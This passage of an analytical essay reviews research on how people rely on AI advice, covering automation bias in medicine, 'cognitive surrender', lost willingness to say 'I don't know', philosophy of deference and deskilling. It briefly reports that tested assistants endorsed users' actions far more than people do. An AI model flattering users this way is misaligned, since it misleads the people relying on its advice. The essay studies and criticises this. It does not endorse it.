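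As Sánchez points out, every physician had done the training, so the trial can't show how much it helped. Without it they might have done worse. The trial also had no group without AI, so it compares bad advice with good advice and can't show how the physicians would have done alone. Simple warnings don't look much more promising. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review, describes research on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed incorrect AI advice even after researchers told them that the system was unreliable. Qazi and colleagues have since tried a behavioural nudge, in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

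Human advisers can mislead people in much the same way. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. If the café owner's former partner confidently told her that she could leave the lease after a year, she might not read the break clause either.

### When people follow AI too little

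*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, 2025) found the opposite problem among 223 dermatologists. They looked at 24 sets of images of skin lesions and rated each on a slider from "definitely benign" to "definitely malignant". They then saw the judgement of an AI that was right in 19 of the 24 cases, and could change their rating.

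In 1,384 decisions, the dermatologist's first answer was wrong and the AI's was right. The dermatologists corrected only 139 of these answers, a relative AI reliance of 10%. In another 569 decisions, the dermatologist's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong. The dermatologists kept their answer in 487 of these, a relative self-reliance of 86%. Their overall accuracy rose by about one percentage point, to 65%.

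The 10% figure may slightly understate how much the dermatologists used the AI's advice, because any answer near the middle of the slider counted as wrong. For example, a dermatologist who moved from 20 to 55 on a malignant lesion had taken the advice seriously but was still marked wrong. On average, though, the dermatologists moved only about a tenth of the way towards the AI's answer, so they gave it little weight.

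The dermatologists resisted the AI, whereas the radiologists gave in to it. The dermatologists had to commit to an answer before they saw the AI's, which perhaps made them keener to defend their own. The radiologists had also just seen ten correct suggestions in a row, which may have made them more trusting. Neither study alone shows that doctors in general trust AI too much or too little.

Underreliance can also do harm. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* examined cancers that screening had missed. It found that the AI had recommended recalling some of these women for further tests, but the human readers who settled disagreements had overruled it. In around half of these cases, the AI had correctly marked where the cancer was.

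Evidence from settings closer to an ordinary doctor's appointment is less clear. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes 260 spoken consultations between 13 family doctors in Spain and simulated patients. In 140 of them, an AI assistant listened in and showed the doctor possible diagnoses. In the other 120, it produced the same kind of suggestions but did not show them to the doctor.

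The doctor's main diagnosis agreed with the wrong suggestion in 29 of 51 consultations (56.9%) when the suggestion was displayed and in 19 of 47 (40.4%) when it was hidden. The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.09). After adjustment, the results were compatible with anything from a small reduction in agreement to an increase of 37 percentage points, so the study does not establish overreliance or rule out a large amount of it.

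The hidden suggestions are the most useful part of the design. Doctors and AI often find the same cases misleading, so without this comparison a reader might have blamed the AI for all 29 errors, most of which the doctors would probably have made anyway. Choudhury and colleagues had no such comparison, so some of the wrong recommendations that their participants accepted may have matched what the participants already thought.

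The AI also improved the doctors' results overall. They included the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of assisted consultations and 62.3% of unassisted ones. The company that makes the assistant took part in the research. The doctors in the unassisted group could not look anything up, which probably made the AI look more helpful than it would be in a real clinic.

### Planted errors and rare errors

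Researchers plant errors because natural ones may be too rare to study with a few dozen people. The suggestions given to the radiologists were wrong for 30% of the test images, and half of the altered recommendations given to the physicians in Pakistan contained errors. Sánchez notes that the error rate in the mammography experiment was far higher than in systems in clinical use. These experiments can therefore show that people are susceptible to wrong advice, but not how much harm it does in practice.

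The number of misclassified mammograms depends heavily on the AI's error rate. If the AI gave wrong suggestions for 300 of every 1,000 mammograms, the inexperienced radiologists would misclassify about 240 of those 300. If it were wrong on only 20 of every 1,000, they would misclassify about 16. Even if they stopped expecting errors and accepted every wrong suggestion, the total would rise only to 20. These totals include mistakes the radiologists would have made without the AI.

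A Swedish trial of breast screening, which Sánchez discusses, supports a less alarming view of overreliance. It randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each image, or to screening with AI support. AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard screening. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common in the AI group, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76. Some radiologists may well have followed wrong suggestions from the AI, but not often enough to cancel out the benefit on these measures. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

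Rare errors do less harm in total, but each one may be harder to notice. If an assistant is wrong once in 500 answers, someone who checks them all will find nothing wrong 499 times, and most people would stop checking long before that. An experiment with many errors could therefore make people more watchful than they would be at work. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* warns in its discussion that when a test set contains unusually many cancers, readers may become more vigilant and correct more mistakes than they would in routine screening.

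People don't necessarily become vigilant when recommendations are often wrong. Choudhury and colleagues told participants after each case whether the recommendation had been right. More than half of the recommendations were wrong, and participants still accepted half of those.

The café owner gets much less feedback than that. If the assistant makes a mistake in a recipe, she will know the same afternoon. If it accepts a bad sales forecast, she may not find out until the following winter, and by then it may have given her hundreds of useful answers about suppliers and staff rotas. Those answers are good reason to trust it on those subjects, but they are little evidence of whether it can predict how many people will come to a new café.

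### What makes people more or less susceptible

More experienced readers were less swayed by AI errors in both image-reading experiments that compared readers at different levels. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, an AI marked weak spots in blood vessels on brain scans where there were none. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable without the AI but only 23% with it. Among very experienced readers, the figure was 63% with or without the AI. However, the study had only nine readers, and the very experienced radiologists in the study by Dratsch and colleagues were more affected by AI errors.

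More experienced people may just follow AI less, whether it is right or wrong. Küper found that dermatologists with more experience were less likely to abandon a right answer but also less likely to correct a wrong one. Those who trusted the AI more corrected more of their own mistakes but also gave up more right answers. Making people more or less trusting may therefore only exchange one kind of error for the other, unless they also get better at telling good advice from bad.

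Workload is often blamed for automation bias, and busy people plausibly check less, but neither the flight simulation nor the study by Choudhury and colleagues isolates the effect of workload or time pressure. The students in the flight simulation had little attention to spare because they had to watch a moving target while monitoring the gauges. However, they did not find the task easier with the computer, and the experiment did not compare heavy with light workloads. Choudhury and colleagues gave some participants 45 seconds per case and others unlimited time, but the two groups also saw different cases.

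Unlike a cockpit warning of a few words, a language model assistant can argue for a wrong answer in several fluent, well-organised paragraphs. Sánchez considers it plausible that fluent, confident language makes automation bias worse, but found no study that tested this directly. People can also be misled without such language, as were the students who followed 65% of the wrong instructions from a plain text display.

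Explanations may do little to stop people from following an AI's wrong advice. *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, an AuntMinnieEurope article, describes a study in which clinicians using a systematically biased AI were right 61.7% of the time, and 63.9% when it also explained its predictions, an improvement too small to be statistically significant. Explanations give people something to check, but they may also make wrong advice more convincing, or take so long to check that people don't bother.

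How easily a person can check an AI's advice may matter more than whether it comes with reasons. A radiologist can look at the spot an AI marks on a mammogram, but Sánchez argues that checking an AI's diagnosis for a complicated set of symptoms takes much the same reasoning as making the diagnosis from scratch. This difference could help explain why AI support has done well in breast screening, though nobody has tested the explanation directly.

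Evidence that a person can inspect may lead to less reliance on an AI than an explanation does. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who made more use of the AI's explanations when deciding felt more reliant on the system, while those who made more use of the underlying evidence felt less reliant on it. The associations were fairly weak, and people who were already sceptical may have been more likely to use the evidence. If the assistant tells the café owner that breaking even in six months is realistic because the new street is busy, she has one more reason to agree with it, but if it shows her the first shop's monthly sales next to her forecast, she can see that the first shop took almost two years to break even.

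## When relying on AI becomes outsourcing judgement

In the week before she signs the lease, the café owner adds up her monthly costs on a calculator and keeps taking her blood pressure tablets because her doctor told her to. She asks the assistant for the strongest objections to her plan, and later asks it whether to sign. Only asking whether to sign seems to hand over her judgement, but harder versions of each case make the distinction less clear.

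When she uses a calculator, she still makes the judgement herself, since she picks the numbers and decides what the total means. But if she asks the assistant to calculate whether she can afford the second shop, the answer depends on how fast sales will grow and how much she should set aside for a broken coffee machine. If she doesn't supply these figures, the assistant probably will, and its answer will then be a forecast, not just the arithmetic she asked for.

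She accepts conclusions from her doctor that she couldn't have reached herself, but she has good reasons to trust someone who trained for years and answers to a regulator. Those reasons don't cover every question. A surgeon can tell her how often a knee operation fails, but not whether a better knee is worth six weeks away from the shop.

When she asks for objections, she still has to decide how serious they are. If she then asks the assistant which ones matter and ignores the rest, she hands that decision to the assistant too. She can also ask what to conclude without outsourcing her judgement, for example if she has already written down her own decision and wants to check whether she missed something. Whether she is outsourcing her judgement depends more on what she does with the reply than on how she words the request. A fair test is whether she could afterwards give her own reasons for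 signing and say what would change her mind.

### Offloading and surrender

Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) describe cognitive offloading as using outside supports, such as calculators and satellite navigation, to reduce mental work. The person hands over a bounded task but keeps control of the reasoning.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, contrast offloading with what they call cognitive surrender, in which someone adopts an AI's answer as their own with minimal scrutiny. They extend the common division of thinking into fast intuition (System 1) and slow deliberation (System 2) with a System 3, for reasoning that an AI does outside the brain. Someone who offloads still deliberates and uses the AI's output as one input, whereas someone who surrenders may have a brief hunch but then adopts the AI's answer without deliberating.

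Automation bias refers to the errors people make with automated systems. Surrender refers to how someone arrived at an answer, so a person can surrender to a correct one. Neither this distinction nor the experiments depend on the larger theory that AI amounts to a third system of human thought.

### The assistant that was secretly wrong

Shaw and Nave used questions that tempt people into a particular mistake. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 on its own. The right answer is 5 cents.

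In the first study, 359 people answered seven such questions in a laboratory. Two-thirds had a chatbot based on GPT-4o beside each question, which they could use or ignore. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation.

Participants opened the chat on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7% of the chatbot's right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. The table shows the share of all questions answered correctly, whether or not participants opened the chat. It also includes a later study of 450 people, who each had the chatbot for six questions and worked alone on one.

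| Group | No AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Later study, no incentives or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Later study, incentives and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In Shaw and Nave's first study, correct answers from the chatbot raised accuracy by 25 percentage points and wrong ones lowered it by 14. The chatbot was wrong about half the time, so its users averaged about 51% correct, only 5 points better than people working alone. Their confidence rose by more, to 77 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 65 for people without the chatbot. It was not significantly lower among people who had received more wrong answers.

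Another study gave 485 people the chatbot and limited some of them to 30 seconds per question. When people answered without AI, the limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. Under the limit, people who used the chatbot at least twice answered correctly 71.3% of the time when it was right and 12.1% when it was wrong. Hurried people followed bad advice about as often as people with unlimited time (72.3% and 74.6%). Shaw and Nave's pooled analysis finds more surrender under time pressure, relative to successful rejection of the AI's answer, but most of this relative increase seems to come from people who rejected the wrong answer and then failed to find the right one in time.

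Incentives and feedback helped more. In the later study in the table, some participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after every question whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% among participants who got neither money nor feedback. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, so they hadn't just become suspicious of everything it said. But they still accepted more than half of the wrong answers they looked up. Shaw and Nave always combined the money with the feedback, so we can't tell which of them helped.

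### Surrender or reasonable trust

Across all the studies, which covered 1,372 people and 9,593 answers, participants who consulted the AI when it was wrong followed it 73.2% of the time. Shaw and Nave count all of these answers as surrender. They count another 19.7%, in which people rejected the AI's answer and gave the right one, as offloading. In the remaining 7.1%, people rejected the AI's answer but still got the question wrong.

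These labels imply more about participants' thinking than the data can support, because nobody observed how carefully they thought. Someone who worked through the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing counts as having surrendered, and someone who copied a right answer without reading it isn't in this count. It is also strange to say that people who rejected the AI's answer and solved the problem themselves had offloaded anything.

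The chatbot's wrong answers were also the ones that people tend to give unaided. If a participant already thought the ball cost 10 cents and the chatbot agreed, she would still count as surrendering. A rough calculation for the first study suggests that this happened often. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14 points across all questions, but people opened the chat on only 53% of them. If the chatbot had no effect when people didn't open it, its wrong advice led to about 27 fewer right answers per 100 questions on which they did. They followed the advice on about 80 of those 100. So the AI replaced a right answer with a wrong one in roughly a third of the cases where people followed its wrong advice, and in the rest they would probably have been wrong anyway.

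Participants also had some reason to trust the chatbot. It would ordinarily have been good at helping with short puzzles, and the researchers had hidden the instructions that made it fail. Shaw and Nave concede that surrender is "not inherently irrational", and that deferring to a statistically better system may even be the best choice. Someone who gets 46% of the questions right alone does no worse on average by copying an assistant that is right half the time.

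The group with incentives and feedback is harder to defend in this way. These people got 64.2% right without AI, so copying a source that was right half the time would make them worse off, and the feedback gave them a chance to notice its mistakes. With the chatbot available, they averaged 63.3%, so it didn't help them overall. But they had only six questions in which to learn how unreliable it was. The experiments show that people will often accept a wrong answer they could have corrected, but it is much less certain how often they do so without good reason.

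### Saying "I don't know"

People can also respond to a hard question by declining to answer it. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied this option, which Shaw and Nave had not measured. In five experiments with 3,132 people, they made the tool almost always wrong to try to rule out the explanation that participants were sensibly delegating to a reliable tool.

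Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* and the vehicle that Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Only some could ask an AI. Everyone could write "I don't know" or leave the answer blank, and the researchers counted both as suspension of judgement, which means declining to answer because one doesn't know enough.

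The researchers used Step 3.5 Flash, partly because it got almost all of these questions wrong. When AI was available, the share of questions that participants declined to answer fell from 36% to 6% in the first experiment and from 44% to 3% in the second. The other three experiments also varied whether there was money at stake. When there was, participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer.

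| Experiment | "Don't know", no AI | "Don't know", with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third, no money | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Third, money | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth, no money | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Fourth, money | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth, no money | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fifth, money | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In the fourth experiment, the screen reminded participants of the payments at every question. In the fifth, the AI's answer appeared automatically, like the AI answers above the results in some search engines. Participants declined about as rarely as when they had to ask for the answer.

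The third experiment also measured confidence. Without AI or money, participants rated their confidence at about 30 out of 100 on average and were right 28% of the time, so they judged their own accuracy fairly well. With AI, their average confidence was 76 and they were right 10% of the time.

Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that money would make people say "I don't know" more often, but that AI would weaken this effect. None of the three experiments that tested this prediction supported it. In the fourth experiment, for example, money raised the share of "I don't know" answers by 9 points without AI and by 6 points with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. But participants asked the AI less often and gave more right answers when they could lose money. The researchers conclude that AI changes people's willingness to use their own judgement rather than their ability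 to do so.

Even so, the participants with AI did badly. Based on the figures for the fourth experiment, people who could lose money would have lost an average of about 3 cents over the six questions without AI and about 36 cents with it. They would have broken even by declining every question.

This design shows that the AI's answers weren't worth following, but not that participants were unreasonable to follow them. That depends on what they had grounds to believe, and they never saw the model's name. When the researchers gave the questions to stronger models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, the models were often right about everything except Monica's vehicle. Someone used to such models might reasonably expect a correct answer, and confidence of 76 would be appropriate for an assistant that was right three-quarters of the time.

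People would also say "I don't know" less often with any source they trust. If half of the participants had received a reliable film encyclopedia, they would have declined fewer questions too, without raising concerns about their judgement. The loss of right answers is more troubling. Without incentives, participants answered 27.5% of questions correctly on their own and 9.2% with AI, so some of them must have dropped answers that they knew or could have guessed. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually right.

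The café owner's forecast is more like the film questions than the bat-and-ball problem, because she can't work out from her plan how quickly she will attract customers on the new street. If she admits that she doesn't know, she may ask the landlord for a break clause or keep more cash in reserve. If an assistant confidently predicts eight months in a paragraph about footfall, she could see no reason to do either.

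### The case for deferring

If the assistant were right about most things, it is not obvious that she would have anything to regret. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, gives perhaps the best-known argument that rational people have to take a great deal on trust. It has four main premises:

1. People believe far more than they could ever gather evidence for.
2. A person can have good reason to believe something because she has good reason to think that someone else has the evidence.
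3. An expert who has inquired into a question at length is less likely to be wrong about it than someone who hasn't.
4. Without the expert's training, a layperson often can't assess the evidence, and may not even understand it.

Hardwig concludes that someone who insists on working everything out alone will end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs, and that "rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself". He believes, for example, that the theory of relativity is correct, but doubts that he could ever master the mathematics behind it. A patient whose doctors disagree has a hard choice, but on this view she still shouldn't read up on her illness and diagnose herself.

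The first premise is hard to dispute. *Why think for yourself* draws out its awkward consequence, that thinking for oneself is almost never the best available way to reach the answer. Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, likewise argues that even people who value their autonomy can justify believing on authority.

The second premise causes the most difficulty for AI. Hardwig says a chain of trust has to end with someone who has the evidence. If an assistant correctly reports what trials have found about a blood pressure drug, the chain leads back to the people who ran the trials. When Step 3.5 Flash invented a vehicle for Monica, the chain led back to nobody. The two replies could sound equally confident, so the user would need another reason to trust the assistant, such as a good record on similar questions.

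Hardwig suggests checking one expert by asking others, and a user can similarly ask a second assistant the same question. This would probably expose many mistakes, but it would not have helped with Monica's vehicle, because the three stronger models that Marcoccia and colleagues tried also got it wrong.

The third and fourth premises don't always support deferring to the assistant either. It may know more about commercial leases than the café owner does, but she knows more about her regulars, and her former partner may know more about her. On Hardwig's argument, people should defer to whoever has inquired into the question, and for some parts of her plan that is the owner herself.

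### Why understanding might matter more than the answer

Hardwig restricts the argument to matters for which there is evidence, and leaves open how far expertise extends. Many philosophers think that moral questions are different. Alison Hills defended this view in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) and reviewed the debate that followed in *Moral Testimony* (2013). In the later article, she imagines someone who wonders whether it is permissible to eat meat. This person can ask a friend whether animals suffer and simply believe the reply. But if she asks whether eating meat is wrong, is told that it is, and accepts the answer without thinking further, something seems to be missing.

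Hills identifies the missing element as moral understanding, a grasp of why something is right or wrong. It consists of several abilities. A person who understands why an action is wrong can follow someone else's explanation and give one in her own words. She can also draw the conclusion from the reasons and give the reasons for the conclusion, including in new but similar cases.

The argument also assumes that people can't usually acquire these abilities by being told the answer, any more than they can learn to swim from a description, and that the abilities matter in themselves as well as for getting future cases right. Hills adapts Kant's example of a shopkeeper who gives customers the correct change. If the shopkeeper does so only because somebody told him it was right, he isn't acting for the reasons that make it right.

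Other philosophers have disputed each of these steps. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* argues that moral understanding is just the ability to know right from wrong, and that Hills's list of abilities leaves out the importance of first-hand experience. Markovits, in an objection Hills discusses, points out that a patient who takes a medicine on her doctor's word can act for a good reason, and asks why moral advice should be different. A blog post, *testimony and moral understanding* (2013), accepts that relying on testimony is often less than ideal but denies that this makes it bad, or that people would understand more if they ignored reliable advice.

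Hills concludes that trusting someone else's moral verdict is usually less than ideal but not always wrong, and that some people would do better to follow good advice than to rely on their own poor judgement. She cites Karen Jones's example of Peter, who is committed to opposing sexism but bad at recognising it. When the women he knows tell him that a man is sexist, he should believe them even if he can't see why. Hills also doesn't object to talking a moral problem through with other people, because that exercises understanding.

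This gives a better reason to separate asking for objections from asking for a verdict. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) make a similar distinction in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, between people who change their minds because an AI's reasons convince them, which can help them grow, and people who defer to it. In the first of their three studies, participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy than AI, but AI advice on everyday dilemmas persuaded them as much as human advice did.

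It is hard to tell from the outside which of these has happened. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) gave people dilemmas about whether to sacrifice one life to save several. Some participants joined a video call with six actors, who all chose the option that a control group tended to reject. Four of the actors answered before the participant did. Other participants first heard a synthetic voice, supposedly an AI, choose that option, either with a sentence or two of justification or with none. The voice swayed people more when it gave reasons, almost as much as the actors did. Perhaps the reasons convinced them, or perhaps a mention of the "principle of double effect" just made the AI sound authoritative. To find out, the researchers could have asked participants to explain the choice in their own words and then apply the same reasoning to a new dilemma.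 Being able to do this is roughly what Hills means by understanding.

### Facts, taste, morals and the choice of a life

The objection to deferring to an AI applies more to some questions than to others. The philosopher Ernest Sosa distinguished questions of value, which people seek to understand for themselves, from practical questions, on which they want correct information and can take it from an authority. Kallestrup and Cavasin, who describe this division in *Epistemic Deferral, Gnoseology and Intellectual Ethics*, think it is too simple, because ordinary knowledge also matters on questions of value and standards of intellectual conduct also matter on practical ones.

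The objection is weak on plain matters of fact. If the café owner wants to know whether her lease lets her leave after a year, she only needs a correct answer from a reliable source. Understanding the clause would help her, particularly if she later has to negotiate another one, but she loses little of importance by trusting a good solicitor. The same is true of an assistant if she has comparable grounds for trusting it.

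Questions of taste often contain a factual question. An assistant may have a good idea of which wall colours customers tend to like, and a business owner can reasonably take its word for that. But she has to see for herself whether she finds dark green beautiful. Hills notes that philosophers have raised similar doubts about accepting other people's verdicts on art. Still, if she paints the wall green on the assistant's advice and never much likes it, she has only wasted a tin of paint.

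The objection is stronger for moral questions. Suppose the manager of the first shop is about to take out a mortgage and asks the owner whether his job is safe. She knows that if the new café fails, she may have to close both. She asks the assistant whether to tell him and follows its advice to do so. This may well be right. But if the advice was her only reason, she will have little to say when he asks why she didn't tell him sooner, and she will have to consult the assistant again when a supplier asks whether it is safe to extend her credit.

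Peter's example gives a reason to defer, because people in a quarrel tend to favour themselves and may be wise to trust an impartial outsider over their own sense of who was right. But the assistants Cheng and colleagues tested were much more likely than people to endorse what users had done. An assistant that shares a user's bias in her own favour would be a poor choice of adviser even if Hills were wrong about understanding.

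Choices about one's own life mix all of these. The chance that a second café will fail is a factual matter, and the owner should want the best estimate she can get. But the assistant can't look up how much she would mind missing her daughter's bedtime for two years. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) observes that personal and moral advice may have no single correct answer, and without one, Hardwig's argument has no established expertise to rely on.

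The owner can still be wrong about herself, since people misjudge what will make them happy. Her former partner may remember how miserable she was the last time she worked every weekend. She should take that evidence seriously, but she still has to decide how much weekends matter. An assistant that knows only what she has typed this week has less to offer, and its verdict will largely depend on how she described the choice.

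*Why AI may undermine phronesis and what to do about it* (Tsai and Ku, 2024) discusses the worry that AI could weaken phronesis, Aristotle's term for practical wisdom. It looks for a middle position, recommending that people exercise their own reason as much as possible while heeding the output of a superintelligent AI whenever possible. The advice is sensible until the two conflict. If the owner has thought hard and wants to sign, and a far more capable system advises against it, she has to decide whether heeding the advice means obeying it or just reconsidering her decision.

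Bracker and van Woudenberg (2026), in *Infringements of AI on Epistemic Autonomy*, treat independence of mind as a matter of degree. On their account, it includes trusting others with good reason as well as figuring things out for oneself. So the owner could leave the lease to a solicitor and the tax to an accountant and still be thinking for herself about the café. She would be outsourcing her judgement if she let the AI decide whether the risk is worth it to her, or if she trusted its facts with no reason to think it reliable.

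### Asking for an explanation as well as a result

As part of an experiment for its 2027 conference, STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires authors to submit a video in which one of them explains the work. A proof's correctness does not depend on who wrote it, but the programme committee says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them.

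The conference lets both authors and reviewers use AI. An author can hand over as much of the work as she likes, provided that someone on the paper can explain the result. This requirement is close to the distinction between offloading and surrender. The video tests whether someone can explain the work in their own words, which is one of the abilities on Hills's list.

Researchers have practical reasons to want to understand a proof. Someone who understands it can say which step is likely to generalise, answer a colleague who doubts the proof, and notice if the theorem doesn't quite solve the problem it was meant for. Others can build on a correct proof that nobody understands, but they have no one to ask about it.

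A video is an imperfect test, because an author can rehearse a script that an AI wrote. Answering a live question about a slightly different problem, another ability Hills describes, would be harder to prepare for. The bank's lending officer could test the café owner this way by closing the spreadsheet and asking what happens to her forecast if the manager leaves in March.

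## Whether unused judgement weakens

Suppose the lending officer closes the spreadsheet and asks what happens if the manager leaves in March, and the café owner doesn't know. She may not have thought about it this time because the assistant built the forecast. She may have been able to answer such questions two years ago but be out of practice now. Or she may never have learned to forecast because an assistant has always done it for her.

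Each of these possibilities needs different evidence, though people who worry about AI often treat them as one. Researchers can show that people think less while they have an AI just by comparing them with people working alone, as Shaw and Nave did. To show that people lose an ability, researchers have to test them without AI before they start using it and again afterwards, alongside a similar group that never used it. Without that group, any decline could be due to something else that changed in the meantime. To show that people never acquire an ability, researchers have to follow beginners, some learning with AI and some without, and later test them all unaided. In both cases, the final test should come some time after the AI is taken away, since people who have just lost a convenient tool may do worse because they are annoyed, not because they are less able.

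Very few studies do all this. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that controlled experiments can measure learning but not on a large scale, while AI companies' records cover huge numbers of people but don't show what anyone has learned.

### Endoscopists without their AI

Deskilling is the loss of an ability through lack of practice after a tool takes over the work. The best-known evidence of it comes from colonoscopy, in which an endoscopist guides a camera through the colon and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves.

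In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021. The centres then used it only on certain days, so the researchers could compare 795 colonoscopies from the three months before its introduction with 648 unaided ones from the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had almost 28 years of experience on average. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the system was introduced and in 22.4% of those examined without it afterwards. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

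But AI wasn't the only thing that changed. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. Busier endoscopists may look less carefully, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. The researchers had no record of how long each inspection took, a gap that Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers important. All four centres introduced the AI within three weeks of each other, so there was no centre without it for comparison. Detection also fell most at the two centres where it had started highest, as one would expect if their early figures had been partly luck.

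With the AI switched on, endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the 28.4% they found before they started using it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI, because they compare it with endoscopists whom AI has already made worse. But a heavier workload or a different mix of patients would also have lowered detection rates both with and without AI.

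Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists before they had AI, while they used it, and after they lost access to it. The researchers counted patients with a polyp of at least 5 mm instead of patients with an adenoma, so only the changes within each row of this table are comparable.

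| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. The Polish endoscopists worked without AI on some days but still used it on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any loss may be temporary.

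However, their trial doesn't rule out a lasting loss. The data are consistent with a fall of about five percentage points in the experienced group, nearly as large as the Polish one. These endoscopists also got no measurable benefit from the AI, so they may never have depended on it. The less experienced group was still learning, which could hide a loss, and three of its seven members performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

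Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed endoscopists at a Japanese centre for three years, with AI in half of the examination rooms. Detection in the rooms without AI did not decline. Three years of extra practice could have offset some loss here too, but any such loss was small enough for ordinary experience to make up. Sánchez treats the Polish result as a signal that needs testing, which seems right.

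### Practice that never happens

There is stronger evidence that people learn less when an AI does their practice for them. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave adults fraction problems to solve. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar, preloaded with the solutions, so they could get an answer just by typing "answer?" After about a dozen problems, the researchers removed the AI without warning, and everyone did three more alone.

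In the first experiment, people who had previously had AI help solved 57% of the last three problems, compared with 74% for people who had worked alone throughout. But the researchers had left out anyone who solved too few of the earlier problems, and the AI helped weak participants meet that cutoff. This excluded 43 of the 163 people without AI but only 6 of the 191 with it. The researchers repeated the experiment with 585 people, screening them first with an unaided test, and the gap shrank to 71% for those who had had AI help against 77% for those who hadn't. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, the figures were 76% and 89%.

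People don't forget how to do fractions in a quarter of an hour, so the results probably combine missed practice with less willingness to try. People who worked alone had just practised on a dozen problems, while most of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. There was no penalty for skipping, and the AI group skipped more of the final problems, though this difference was not statistically significant in the repeat experiment. Liu and colleagues tested everyone immediately and acknowledge that they don't know whether the effect lasts even for hours.

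In the repeat experiment, people who had asked the AI for hints solved 76% of the final problems, about as many as those who had worked alone. Those who had asked for answers solved 65%. The hint and answer groups had done about equally well on the first test, but people chose how to use the AI, and those who wanted hints may have cared more about the task.

A school trial by Bastani and colleagues (2025) lasted longer. According to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026), about 1,000 high-school students practised maths with or without unrestricted access to GPT-4. Those with access did 48% better than the others during practice, but 17% worse in a later exam taken without GPT-4. The researchers assigned the AI at random and tested everyone later, which is close to the right design for showing that people fail to acquire an ability. Liu and colleagues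 add that a version of the AI tutor designed to support learning did less harm.

Rismanchian and colleagues examined whether the same thing was happening outside experiments, using ten years of records from ALEKS, an online maths platform. Students can paste its word problems into a chatbot and copy the answers back, but a chatbot is much less help with its graph problems, which require students to read a plot and manipulate it on the screen. If students were using AI, they should have sped up on word problems but not on graph problems after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

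Over the next eleven quarters, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems, and the time high-school students spent fell by 31%. The drop was 9% in middle school and not detectable in Grade 5. In a separate placement test, students sped up on word problems only when unsupervised.

The researchers measured knowledge with placement test questions that the platform had assigned at random. When students were supervised, their odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems. If 60% of students used to get a problem right, about 53% would after such a fall. Without supervision, the odds rose by 85%.

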